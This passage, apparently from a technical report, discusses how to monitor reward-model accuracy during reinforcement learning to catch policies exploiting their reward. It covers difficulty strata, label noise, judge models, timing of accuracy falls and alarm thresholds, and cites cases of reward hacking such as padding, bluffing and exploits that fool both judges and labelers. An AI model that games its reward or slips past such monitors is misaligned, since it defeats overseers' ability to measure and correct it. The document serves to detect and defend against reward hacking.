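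The rows also show that a poorly suited reward model is most noticeable on easy comparisons. On the helpfulness data, the helpfulness model beats the safety model by 16.1 points on "significantly better" comparisons, 2.5 points on the weakest ones, and 7.0 points overall. An average that includes many near-ties therefore dilutes the difference between a reward model that suits the data and one that doesn't. The safety model in this test was working outside its field and was not being exploited, so the figures are a related measurement, not evidence about exploitation. Still, they are a good reason to watch the easy stratum most closely.

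Meta's test set is also useful for monitoring because it covers responses from a succession of policies. Annotations arrived in weekly batches, and Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each one. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered new comparisons with the latest chat models to update the reward model. A single accuracy over the whole test set averages across these stages, so a team that wants to see change should score each batch separately.

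Each pair of responses came from two different model variants, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature. These responses probably differ more than two samples from one policy would, so the percentages in the table don't show what to expect when monitoring within-policy comparisons.

### Accuracy when both responses score highly

Bai and colleagues looked at difficulty a year earlier, using reward-model scores instead of ratings. They grouped comparisons by score margin and measured how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, accuracy at a margin of Δ should be 1/(1 + e^−Δ). Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed this curve closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right a little more often than their margins implied.

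Bai and colleagues then kept only the comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised it. They gave three reasons. Telling good responses apart may take more ability than telling good from bad, the training data contain few very good responses, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

All three reasons apply to a successful run, because training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses. Bai and colleagues concluded that further training would bring diminishing returns once scores were high enough.

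Their data also left out comparisons on which the crowdworker had given the weakest available preference rating. Llama 2's test set included such comparisons, and its reward models did worst on them. Accuracies from the two projects are therefore not comparable. If a team changes its rule for discarding near-ties during monitoring, accuracies from before and after the change are not comparable either.

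### Asking people how strong their preference is

The simplest way to sort comparisons by difficulty is to ask the labelers, as Meta did. This costs little extra, and recent evidence suggests that their answers are informative.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested stated preference strength on HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators rate each preference from 1 to 3. The test held out one annotator's vote and kept only the cases in which all the remaining annotators favoured the same response. When the others' average strength was low (1.5 or less), the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. At higher strengths, the held-out annotator agreed in all of almost 4,000 votes, so the few disagreements were all among the weak preferences. These rates are a poor guide to agreement across the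 whole dataset, because the test excludes every case in which the other annotators disagreed among themselves.

People are much less consistent when the question is more personal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They picked the same answer in 73.9% of the 46 cases they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of the 29 they had rated "slightly better", so the study dropped the "slightly better" pairs from its tests. With so few repeats, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points and could be partly luck.

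Another weakness of using stated strength in a monitor is that labelers' standards drift. They judge "significantly better" relative to what they are used to seeing, so after a month of polished responses a modest flaw may look significant. The easy stratum would then slowly fill with harder comparisons. A team can check for this by including some old comparisons in each new batch and seeing whether labelers rate them differently than before.

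### Agreement and response time

If several people label each comparison, their agreement can be used to measure its difficulty. Unanimous labels are also more likely to be right. Suppose each of four labelers independently picks the wrong response on 25% of comparisons. All four are right in 31.6% of cases and all four are wrong in 0.4%, so a unanimous label is wrong about 1.2% of the time. A label backed by three of the four is wrong 10% of the time. The drawback is that each comparison needs four labels instead of one.

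Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compared several of these signals on the same data in *ResponseRank*. Their method trains a reward model on comparisons ranked from strongest to weakest preference, so a signal that tracks preference strength should produce a better reward model. They applied the method to MultiPref, a public dataset with four annotations per comparison, and repeated each experiment 30 times with different data splits.

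Ranking by annotator agreement raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. It also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. Ranking by stated strength of preference ("slight" or "clear") added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by response time, on the theory that people decide faster when the choice is obvious, did not help.

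The result for stated strength may look worse than it should. The method could rank two comparisons only if the same annotator had given them different strengths, and having just two options limited how many pairs it could rank. The failure of response time may also be specific to this dataset. MultiPref's annotators had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the time spent deciding. In their simulations, where the timings carried information, the method needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary training.

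These experiments tested the signals as training data, and nobody seems to have compared them as strata for a monitor. This indirect evidence favours agreement over stated strength and gives no reason to build a monitor around response time. It also supports comparing strengths within one annotator where possible, since people differ in how fast they work and how readily they say "much better". If the team changes labelers during a run, it should check whether the sizes of the strata jump on the same day.

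### Letting other models judge the difficulty

Human ratings are too slow for frequent checks, so a team may want to use a model to sort the comparisons. One option is to average the margins from several reward models, called an ensemble.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data in different random orders. They measured the strength of each preference by subtracting the score of the other response from the score of the response labelled better, then averaging this difference across the ten models. In one comparison, one response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied one, and the mean difference was 9.16 in favour of the refusal. In another, both responses to a request for a running routine asked the user similar questions, and the mean difference was 0.0027.

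To check whether this number was informative, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation comparisons by strength, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4's labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the group with the lowest values.

The ten models were confident about that last group, so it isn't hard. Its strongly negative values mean that the models preferred the response that humans had labelled worse, and GPT-4 usually agreed with them. Wang and colleagues treat such cases as labelling mistakes, and found that flipping the labels improved the reward models they trained. About a quarter of their training comparisons had a negative mean.

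In a monitor, flipping or discarding these comparisons could remove the evidence of exploitation. When an exploit fools the whole ensemble, people prefer one response but every reward model scores the other much higher. The safe procedure is to sort comparisons by the absolute value of the mean margin and have someone read those on which a confident ensemble contradicts the label.

The ensemble should also be as independent of the monitored reward model as possible, because ten models trained on the same data will make many of the same mistakes. A small model can be enough for sorting. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model labelled comparisons for a model ten times its size. The larger model reached an average accuracy of 70.0% when trained on the 30% of comparisons the small one was most confident about, and 66.7%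 when trained on all of them. This was an experiment on training data, but it suggests that even a weak model can pick out the clearer comparisons.

The other option is to ask a stronger model to grade both responses and use the difference between the grades. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, defined difficulty this way, using grades that came with their data. The size of the hard stratum depended heavily on the cut-off. Roughly half of the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, had grades less than 1.0 apart. With a cut-off of 0.5, only 7,387 pairs (12%) counted as hard. A team should therefore set its cut-offs before the run and keep them unchanged.

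Grades can be coarse, and a judge may use the scale differently from one day to the next. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids grades by showing a language model two comparisons at once and asking which has the larger gap in quality. A monitoring team could keep a few reference comparisons of known difficulty and ask whether each new comparison has a larger or smaller gap than those.

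A judge that supplies both the difficulty and the reference label can get both wrong at once. If the policy's padding misleads the judge, it will record the padded response as much better, and the reward model's error will appear as a correct answer on an easy comparison. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, acknowledges a similar circularity. Language models made its labels, so other language models may do well on it merely because they judge similarly. The benchmark also excludes pairs of reports more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. This suits a test meant to separate strong reward models, but a monitor with the same rule would discard the comparisons on which gross errors are easiest to see.

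It is sensible to have an unrelated judge sort every batch by difficulty, and to have people rate how strongly they prefer one response over the other in the smaller sample they label. If the comparisons the judge considers easy no longer match the ones people find easy, the judge has become unreliable on the current policy's responses.

### The reward model's own margin

The margin of the reward model being monitored is the wrong measure of difficulty to use for strata, because the model's own scores would then determine how difficult its test is. It is the easiest measure to obtain, since the team already has it.

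Suppose a pair contains one response that answers the question and one exploit, and any person would find the comparison easy. If the reward model scores the exploit 0.1 higher, the pair goes into the hard stratum, where mistakes seem excusable. If the reward model later scores the exploit 4 higher, the same pair moves to the easy stratum, even though only the reward model has changed. Retraining can also move pairs between strata by changing the scale of the scores.

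The margin is still useful for finding confident errors. If the reward model is calibrated, the expected number of errors in a batch is the sum of 1/(1 + e^|Δ|) over its comparisons. For 200 comparisons with margins of about 3, that is between 9 and 10 errors. If people disagree with the reward model on 30 of them, it has become overconfident on these responses. This check needs no correction for label noise if the labels are the same kind as those used to train the reward model, because the calibrated curve describes agreement with noisy labels.

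*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a recent example of how accuracy varies with confidence. Its predictor, a simple regression on 12 features of the two responses, was right on 72.8% of the clear preferences overall, 83.7% of the half it was most confident about, and 88.8% of the most confident quarter. Calculated from these published figures, accuracy by quarter, from most to least confident, was about 89%, 79%, 61% and 63%. Accuracy was clearly higher in the more confident half, but confidence did not predict accuracy within the less confident half.

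Errors made with high confidence are worth examining closely because they often share a cause. When Bai and colleagues tested a reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it was confidently wrong on three. Each time, it preferred a well-written but misleading response to one that admitted not knowing the answer. A policy trained against that reward model could earn more reward by bluffing. Three examples are weak evidence, but they identify the possible problem much more specifically than an accuracy percentage could.

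### How label noise shrinks a fall

Even on a well-chosen stratum, some reference labels are wrong. Let a be the reward model's true accuracy, and let e be the share of labels that are wrong. If the labelers' mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, then

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The first term counts comparisons where the reward model and the label are both right. The second counts those where both are wrong, which also count as agreement. With 25% of labels flipped, a true accuracy of 90% appears as 70% and one of 80% appears as 65%, so a 10-point fall in true accuracy appears as a 5-point fall.

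If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the measured change in accuracy is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the highest possible measured accuracy is 1 − e. Harder strata have noisier labels, so the same true fall in accuracy produces a smaller measured fall. This is another reason to expect the clearest signal from easy comparisons.

To estimate e, a team can label part of each batch twice. If two labelers each make independent mistakes at rate e, they agree with probability A = (1 − e)² + e², which rearranges to

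1 − 2e = √(2A − 1).

Under this formula, the repeat rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply error rates of about 15% for "much better" and 29% for "slightly better". A true fall of 10 points would then appear as about 7 points in the "much better" stratum and 4 in the "slightly better" one. These figures are rough because they come from very few repeats. They also leave out any mistake that a person makes both times, because they are based on how often people agree with themselves.

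A reward model's maximum possible accuracy can be higher than the labelers' agreement rate, although people often treat the two as equal. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If their risk of a mistake, e, was the same on every comparison, it was about 16%, and a perfect reward model would have matched about 84% of the labels. If they instead never erred on some comparisons and guessed at random on the rest, the maximum was 72.6%. The actual maximum is presumably between these two figures, so a reward model whose accuracy equals the agreement rate may still have room to improve.

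The error rate can also change during a run. After *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on prompts with images, rewrote its instructions for annotators, the share of comparisons on which all three annotators agreed rose from 63% to 75%. If a similar change cut e from 25% to 15% halfway through a run, a reward model with a constant true accuracy of 85% would appear to improve from 67.5% to 74.5%, which is enough to mask a serious decline. Discussion between annotators can have the same effect. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, it raised agreement from 63% to about 85%, but labels agreed in discussion are no longer independent, so the formula for e doesn't apply to them.

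The assumption that the labelers' mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's matters even more. Suppose the reward model's true accuracy again falls from 90% to 80%, but the new errors come from an exploit that also fools every labeler. The labels on those comparisons are wrong in the same way as the reward model, so each error counts as a success, and observed accuracy rises from 70% to 72.5%. No correction based on e can undo this, because the label noise is no longer random.

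### Reading each stratum

A fall in accuracy on easy comparisons is more worrying than a fall on hard ones. People can plainly see which response is better, so the fall probably isn't explained by the policy's responses becoming more similar. More likely, the reward model has started to make gross errors on what the policy now writes, or something has happened to the labels. Repeating some older comparisons in the batch will help tell these apart, since a problem with the labelers should affect those comparisons too.

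*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives an example of a gross error, although no policy was being trained. On comparisons where users had a strong preference, an off-the-shelf reward model that could see the user's stored facts was right only 52.9% of the time. It chose the personalized answer in 81.1% of cases, while users did so in 45.0%. A policy trained against this reward model could raise its score by mentioning the user's personal details, whether or not they help.

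A fall in accuracy on hard comparisons is weaker evidence of exploitation, because the responses may have become more alike. In that case, labelers will also disagree and choose "unsure" more often. If their agreement holds steady while accuracy falls, growing similarity doesn't explain the fall, and the policy may have found a subtle exploit, such as slight padding, that never makes a response obviously worse.

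Similarity between responses can push accuracy down towards 50% but not below it, because when two responses are equally good, the reward model's choice has an even chance of matching the label. Random label noise also moves accuracy towards 50% but not past it. If accuracy on the hard stratum stays well below 50% over a reasonable number of comparisons, the reward model is favouring something that people dislike, even if the responses differ only slightly.

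Plotting the size of each stratum also helps, because an improving policy may produce too few easy within-policy comparisons to measure accuracy on them. If so, the team can sample more prompts to find more easy comparisons, or use easy cross-checkpoint comparisons and plot them as a separate series.

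## How reward-model accuracy changes during RL training

A fall in accuracy gives useful warning only if it comes before the policy's true quality peaks. Theory gives good reason to expect accuracy to fall, and some arithmetic suggests it should often fall early, but there is very little direct evidence. Among the closest studies, only one tracked accuracy on pairs of the current policy's own outputs during training, and its policy chose points on a square instead of writing text. The others recorded calibration, the spread of scores or true quality, and none reports a lead time for a language model.

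### Why a frozen reward model gets worse

A reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the compromise that fits best where the data lie. Ackermann and colleagues work out what happens when the policy then moves away from those data. Write L_π(θ) for the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs sampled from policy π. With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy π₀, training finds the parameters θ₀ that minimize L_π₀. For the current policy π, other parameters θ* would minimize the loss. By definition,

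L_π(θ₀) ≥ L_π(θ*).

The two sides are typically equal only at the first training step, before the policy has changed. More data from the starting policy can't close the gap, because the gap remains even with unlimited data.

Suppose people like answers of 300 words best, and like an answer less the further its length is from 300. The reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The starting policy writes answers spread evenly between 100 and 300 words, so the reward model learns "longer is better" and is always right about these answers. Training then makes the answers longer.

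| Length of the policy's answers | Average distance from 300 words | Within-policy accuracy | Cross-checkpoint accuracy against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–300 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 150–350 | 62.5 | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| 200–400 | 50 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 250–450 | 62.5 | 12.5% | 71.9% |
| 300–500 | 100 | 0% | 50% |

True quality is highest when answers are 200 to 400 words long. By the time answers reach that length, within-policy accuracy has dropped from 100% to 50%, so an alarm set at 90% would have gone off before quality peaked. Another million comparisons from the starting policy would not change these figures.

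The inequality compares two reward models on the same pairs, so it doesn't establish whether the frozen model's own loss rises as the policy changes, which is what a team monitoring training would see. Ackermann and colleagues bound the gap by the sum of two terms, one of which is this rise, L_π(θ₀) − L_π₀(θ₀). They state that both terms become positive once the policies differ, but only the sum has to be at least zero. If the new pairs are easier to tell apart, the frozen model's loss can fall even while a better fit becomes possible. Loss can also rise without a drop in accuracy if the reward model becomes overconfident but ranks every pair as before.

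### When accuracy should fall

A simplified model of training gives a more precise idea of the timing. Suppose each update raises the log-probability of a response in proportion to how far its score r is above the policy's average for that prompt. Average true quality Q then changes at the rate

dQ/dt = η Cov(r, q)

where q is the true quality of a response, η is the learning rate, and the covariance is taken over the current policy's responses to the prompt. Quality rises as long as higher scores tend to go with better responses, and it peaks when they no longer do.

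If scores and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, accuracy on within-policy pairs with error-free labels is

A = 0.5 + arcsin(ρ)/180°.

Accuracy therefore reaches 50% exactly when the covariance reaches zero, so a fall from, say, 75% to 50% happens entirely before the peak. The correlation is 0.71 at 75% accuracy, 0.45 at 65% and 0.16 at 55%. If nothing else changes, a policy still improves about two thirds as fast after its reward model's accuracy drops from 75% to 65%.

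The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning suggests how early reward-model accuracy might fall. Its slope, β ln(d*/d), shrinks steadily to zero at the peak d*. Suppose that the proxy score grows in proportion to d, and that the spread of scores and of quality stays constant. A reward model with 75% accuracy a tenth of the way to the peak would then have about 64% a quarter of the way there and 57% halfway. An alarm set for a 10-point fall would go off about a quarter of the way to the peak. That may be too early, because the policy would have made only 60% of the gain it would reach at the peak. These figures depend on a fitted curve and several assumptions, so they need testing before anyone uses them to plan.

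Quality can also peak while accuracy is high, because accuracy ignores how bad each error is. Suppose that all score margins are equal and the reward model ranks nine out of ten pairs correctly. If the quality difference in the tenth pair is nine times as large as in each of the others, the covariance is already zero, and training has stopped improving quality even though accuracy is still 90%.

Cross-checkpoint accuracy should give less warning late in a run, when it nearly equals the current policy's win rate over the starting policy. That win rate measures true quality, so it can't fall before quality does.

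The time available also depends on how fast an exploit spreads. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), which describes the training of a 501-billion-parameter language model, gives an equation for this. If a share p of responses shows some behaviour, the log-odds L = ln[p/(1 − p)] change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg p(1 − p)

where g is the reward advantage of the behaviour, in standard deviations of the scores within a group of responses to one prompt, and κη is a constant fitted on one completed run. With p and g measured before training, the equation predicted whether misbehaviours would spread or die out under different reward functions.

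A rare behaviour changes slowly under this equation because the policy seldom samples it. With constant g, an exploit takes seven times as long to grow from 1% to 10% of responses as from 10% to 50%. If the whole rise takes 10,000 steps, reaching 10% takes about 8,800 and reaching 50% takes only 1,200 more. Labels that arrive 2,000 steps late would miss that last stage. If the log-odds instead rise at a constant rate, as in the simpler model above, the two stages take about equally long. An exploit that has been rare for most of a run may therefore become common before the next check.

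### Evidence that accuracy falls

The one direct measurement comes from a toy experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. The policy picks a point on a square, and a bumpy function gives the true reward at that point. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, too small to represent the function. Its accuracy was good on pairs of points from the starting policy but deteriorated quickly as the policy moved. The true reward improved at first, then got worse.

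Ackermann and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as the cause of the later decline, which would mean that accuracy fell before the peak. But they don't give accuracy figures or a lead time, and a policy on a square is very different from a language model. For their language-model runs, which they used to test retraining on reweighted comparisons, they report win rates and gold-model scores instead of accuracy.

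Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies with different KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people's preference for them fell increasingly far below the reward model's predictions, until the predictions were anti-correlated with people's actual preferences.

That anti-correlation across policies is a late sign of exploitation, though it is sometimes read as support for an accuracy alarm. Predicted and actual preference are positively correlated as long as both rise with optimization, so the correlation can turn negative only after actual preference has started to fall. The experiment shows that a reward model can end up worse than guessing at picking the better policy, but it doesn't show how the model's accuracy on within-policy pairs changed before actual preference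 peaked.

These studies froze the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training the reward model and the agent at the same time, with a user giving feedback throughout. The reward model can then learn from the agent's latest behaviour, so its accuracy depends on how fast labels arrive and how fast the policy changes. A steady accuracy curve in such a run may mean that retraining is keeping up with a policy that continually finds new errors. Leike and colleagues also note that a separate reward model lets developers tell a misaligned reward model from a misaligned policy. To measure lead time, a team needs both accuracy, as evidence about the reward model, and a win rate, as evidence about the policy.

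### A run in which the reward held up

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) recorded a reward during training in much more detail. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 5,584 maths problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward came from a judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, that estimated the probability that an answer was correct without access to the answer key. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze it.

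At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. Software also checked every answer against the key, but the results weren't used in training. Over 100 steps, this produced 25,600 samples with both a reward and a reference label, far more than a team could get from human labelers.

Over the whole run, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074. This is the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual share of correct answers. Its AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.956. A conventional judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.141 and an AUC of 0.943 on the samples from its own run. The better-calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy at every stage, so it never over-rewarded the policy on average.

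These results don't show how accuracy changes during training, because the AUC combines all the steps. It also combines all the problems, so the judge gets credit for recognizing that answers to easy problems are usually right, whereas GRPO uses only differences between answers to the same problem. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, the judge gave that answer the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor break this ranking down by the number of correct answers in the group, but not by training step.

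The gap between average reward and true accuracy, plotted over time, doesn't measure how well the judge ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer 0.7 has no gap, but its AUC is 0.5. The gap can therefore stay steady while the judge becomes much less accurate.

True quality didn't peak and then decline in this run either. The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as in a run that used the answer key as the reward (76.9%). Without a decline, the run can't show whether reward-model accuracy would have fallen first. It is more useful as a check against false alarms, because the policy changed and improved while the available measures of reward quality stayed good. Average answer length grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, which could suggest padding, but the answer-key run had nearly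 the same increase. This was a single run of one small policy, and both authors work for the company that built the judge.

### How a change of prompts affects the reward

In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor kept the same judge but trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems it had mostly failed at the start. The judge's AUC was now 0.89. On average, it gave answers a 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were, so it had gone from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident.

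The policy does not seem to have caused this. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout the 50 steps, with no upward trend, and the policy's accuracy on the standard set still rose to 74.1%. The more likely cause is the choice of problems, because the labelled answers used for calibration covered a mix of difficulties. Because the judge recognized only 65% of correct answers and a large share of all answers were wrong, roughly four in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong. A team that moved to harder prompts mid-run could easily mistake the resulting change for exploitation.

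The reliability of the judge's high scores also depends on the subject. On a benchmark of answers from other models, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 before calibration were correct 87–94% of the time in maths, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74–76% of the time in graduate-level science and coding. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that the judge can't predict whether code will fail a hidden test without running it. If training shifts towards coding, the judge's high scores become less reliable even if the policy's behaviour on each kind of task stays the same.

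A frozen reward can also perform better on the policy's outputs than on older data. The judge's AUC was 0.956 on the policy's samples in the main run, compared with 0.877 on the benchmark's maths answers. The problems differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy, but it illustrates why Ackermann and colleagues' inequality doesn't guarantee that accuracy will fall during training.

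### Runs in which quality peaked

The Beam report describes a clear collapse during helpfulness training. Reflection AI used a generative reward model that compared each policy response with a fixed answer from another model, called an anchor, and gave one of five verdicts. A separate judge measured quality on 455 open-ended prompts, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo, a rating based on wins and losses against other models.

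Under the first training recipe, held-out Elo peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. When the team switched to stronger judges and anchors, Elo levelled off early instead. After the team fixed further exploits, Elo rose throughout the run.

Elo measures the policy's quality, not the reward model's accuracy, so the collapse confirms the problem but doesn't show whether monitoring accuracy would have revealed it earlier. The quality measure looks credible for the final model. The judge predicted it would beat a rival, GLM 5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. That check doesn't cover the policies that collapsed, whose unusual responses might have been harder to judge.

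Reflection AI collected the kind of labels that an accuracy monitor needs. Every two weeks, people compared responses from the latest checkpoints with those of other models on 200 to 300 prompts, and five people judged each pair. The company considers fresh labels on the trained policy's outputs the only reliable way to detect when the reward and human preferences diverge. An alarm based only on these batches could come up to two weeks late, which is too slow to catch a peak early in a run.

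The labels also showed that people's priorities changed as the policy improved. With early, weaker checkpoints, coverage of the request influenced their preferences most. With later checkpoints, focus became more important. People's underlying preferences may have stayed the same, since coverage matters less once every response has enough of it. Either way, a reward model that keeps putting most weight on coverage will agree with people less often, even before the policy learns to exploit that weight.

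*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu et al., 2026) reports a peak in a different kind of system, an image model that edits a photo to make the person appear to wear another garment. A judge model scored 12 attempts at each task, and GRPO trained the image model on those scores. With one type of reward, the judge wrote a checklist for each task and marked every item as passed or failed.

Between iterations 40 and 60, the share of failed items rose from 3% to 15%. A stronger judge from the same model family counted the errors in the finished images, weighting serious ones more heavily. The average weighted count was 6.02 before reinforcement learning, 5.06 at iteration 40 and 5.60 at iteration 60. By this measure, the model had lost more than half of its improvement by iteration 60.

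The rising fail rate means that the reward was falling, which is different from a fall in the reward model's accuracy. The stronger judge also found more errors, so both judges' results indicated that the images were getting worse. In classic over-optimization the reward keeps rising, but here the ordinary reward curve would have revealed the problem without an accuracy monitor. The evaluations took place only at iterations 20, 40 and 60, so it is unclear whether the reward or the image quality started to fall first.

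Another reward in the same study looks more like over-optimization. The judge scored five aspects of each image according to the errors it found, without listing those errors for the calculation. The stronger judge's error count rose from 4.80 at iteration 40 to 5.31 at iteration 60, while the average reward remained 0.018 above its starting value. That average could hardly have moved, because Ikezogwo and colleagues rescaled each score relative to the median of its group, which gives a typical image about 0.525 whether the whole group is good or bad. To check whether reward still tracks quality, a team needs to log the scores before rescaling.

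The study also includes a ranking error from training. A third reward took points off for every error that the judge listed. In one group, the judge listed no errors for an image of a dress that had lost its long sleeves and gave it a perfect 1.000, while an image with the sleeves intact got 0.874. Held-out accuracy counts this kind of mistake, but one group of eight images can't show how common such mistakes were or whether they increased. The quality measure is also uncertain. In a small test of 25 examples, it picked people's favorite image 60% of the time.

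### Why the spread of scores is a poor substitute

The spread of reward-model scores across responses to the same prompt is much easier to log than accuracy because it needs no labels. It shows how strongly the reward model separates the policy's responses, but not whether it ranks them correctly.

Reflection AI found that the spread of scores within a group predicts how fast the reward will rise. In its model of training, the reward rises at the rate κησ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of those scores. With the constant fitted on one run, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in reward across 318 runs. The same reasoning gives a rate of κηρσ_q for true quality, where σ_q is the spread of quality and ρ is the correlation between score and quality. A team can measure σ_R without labels, but it needs labels to learn anything about ρ, which falls when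 the policy exploits the reward model.

The spread of scores can shrink for several reasons. If every score shrinks towards the average by the same factor, accuracy doesn't change. If the policy's responses have become more alike, accuracy will fall towards 50% even if the policy isn't exploiting the reward model. Scores can also saturate or occupy only a small part of the scale, as they did in some of Reflection AI's experiments. When the anchor answers came from mid-sized models, the policy's scores had saturated by the end of training. When the team scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them with an anchor, each group's scores spanned about a quarter of the available range.

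Saturation also lowers measured accuracy by creating ties. If 90% of responses get the top verdict and the rest get the next one down, 82% of random pairs tie. A reward model that orders 80% of the remaining pairs correctly then has an accuracy of only 55.4%, with ties counted as half correct. The sensible response is to find harder anchors, and there may be no exploit to look for.

The spread of scores within a group also affects which qualities improve. In the photo-editing study, scores for leaving the person's face and background unchanged had a within-group standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for placing the garment correctly. Ikezogwo and colleagues think this is why the first quality improved least. The judge may have scored it with perfect accuracy and still given the policy little signal to learn from. When a reward adds up several scores, a team should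 check the spread of each before attributing a lack of progress to scoring errors.

### How to measure lead time

Measuring lead time requires accuracy and true quality from the same checkpoints, in a run where true quality peaks. The checkpoints also have to be close together. If they are 20 steps apart, the alarm might go off at step 20 and the best measured quality might be at step 40. The real peak could then be anywhere between steps 20 and 60, so the lead time could be anywhere from 0 to 40 steps.

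The logs from Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run come close to what is needed to track accuracy within problems during training. In 43% of the groups, some answers were right and others wrong, so an average step supplied about 14 problems for testing whether right answers were ranked above wrong ones, and ten steps would supply about 138. Agnihotri and Kapoor plan to release every answer and reward, which would let others plot this accuracy over time without training anything.

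That curve would show how much accuracy varies in a healthy run. To measure a lead time, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a weaker judge or more steps until the policy's true accuracy starts to fall. Several runs would be better than one because the exploit and how fast it spreads may differ each time. Maths is the easiest place to start because it has an answer key, but a lead time measured there may not apply to open-ended writing.

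## Setting alarm thresholds

No study has measured how far reward-model accuracy falls before a language model's true quality peaks, so a team has to choose a threshold based on its own baseline and how many labels it can afford. It should write the rule down before training starts, because once a run has cost a lot of money and the reward is still rising, it is easy to explain away a drop in accuracy.

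### No universal accuracy threshold

No published work appears to support a universal threshold, such as stopping every run when accuracy falls below 70%. The closest result comes from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies verifiers that accept or reject each answer. It defines J as the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In its model of training, wrong answers disappear when J is above zero and become dominant when J is below zero. Experiments with different amounts of verifier noise showed the same reversal around zero.

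Held-out accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, with ties counted as half, is (1 + J)/2, so J = 0 corresponds to 50%. In the simplified model of training with normally distributed scores, quality also peaks at 50% accuracy, so an alarm set there would go off too late to give early warning.

The evidence doesn't support any particular alarm threshold above 50%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judge models that marked responses against written criteria. Before training, one agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and the other 92%. The policy trained on the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the policy trained on the stronger one was still improving at the last checkpoint. This suggests that accuracy matters, but two judges are too few to establish a threshold.

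A policy can also exploit a reward model that has become more accurate. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), fine-tuning a maths-answer verifier raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. After long training against this verifier, the policy's reward rose sharply without a matching improvement in the policy itself.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, finds that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Two reward models with 80% accuracy can therefore produce very different policies. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests whether a verifier's agreement with a stronger one predicts how well the policy performs, but it doesn't examine which errors cause which outcomes.

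Practical guides give fixed thresholds for other signals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a KL divergence above 15 as a warning sign and recommends stopping if the win rate stalls for 200 steps while the reward rises. These are rules of thumb, and how much KL divergence is useful depends on the reward model and its data.

### Floors, drops and human bands

An absolute floor is the simplest rule, but accuracy varies too much between types of comparison for one floor to suit them all. With a floor of 60%, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model would have set off the alarm on the weakest preferences before RL training began, since its accuracy there was 54.7%. On the "significantly better" comparisons, where it started at 80.7%, its accuracy could have fallen 20 points without setting off the alarm.

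A threshold on the drop from baseline works better because it compares each stratum with its own starting value. The baseline should come from the starting policy and stay fixed for as long as the reward model does. If the team instead compares each checkpoint with the previous one, accuracy can fall by 1 point at each of 15 checkpoints without triggering a 5-point alarm.

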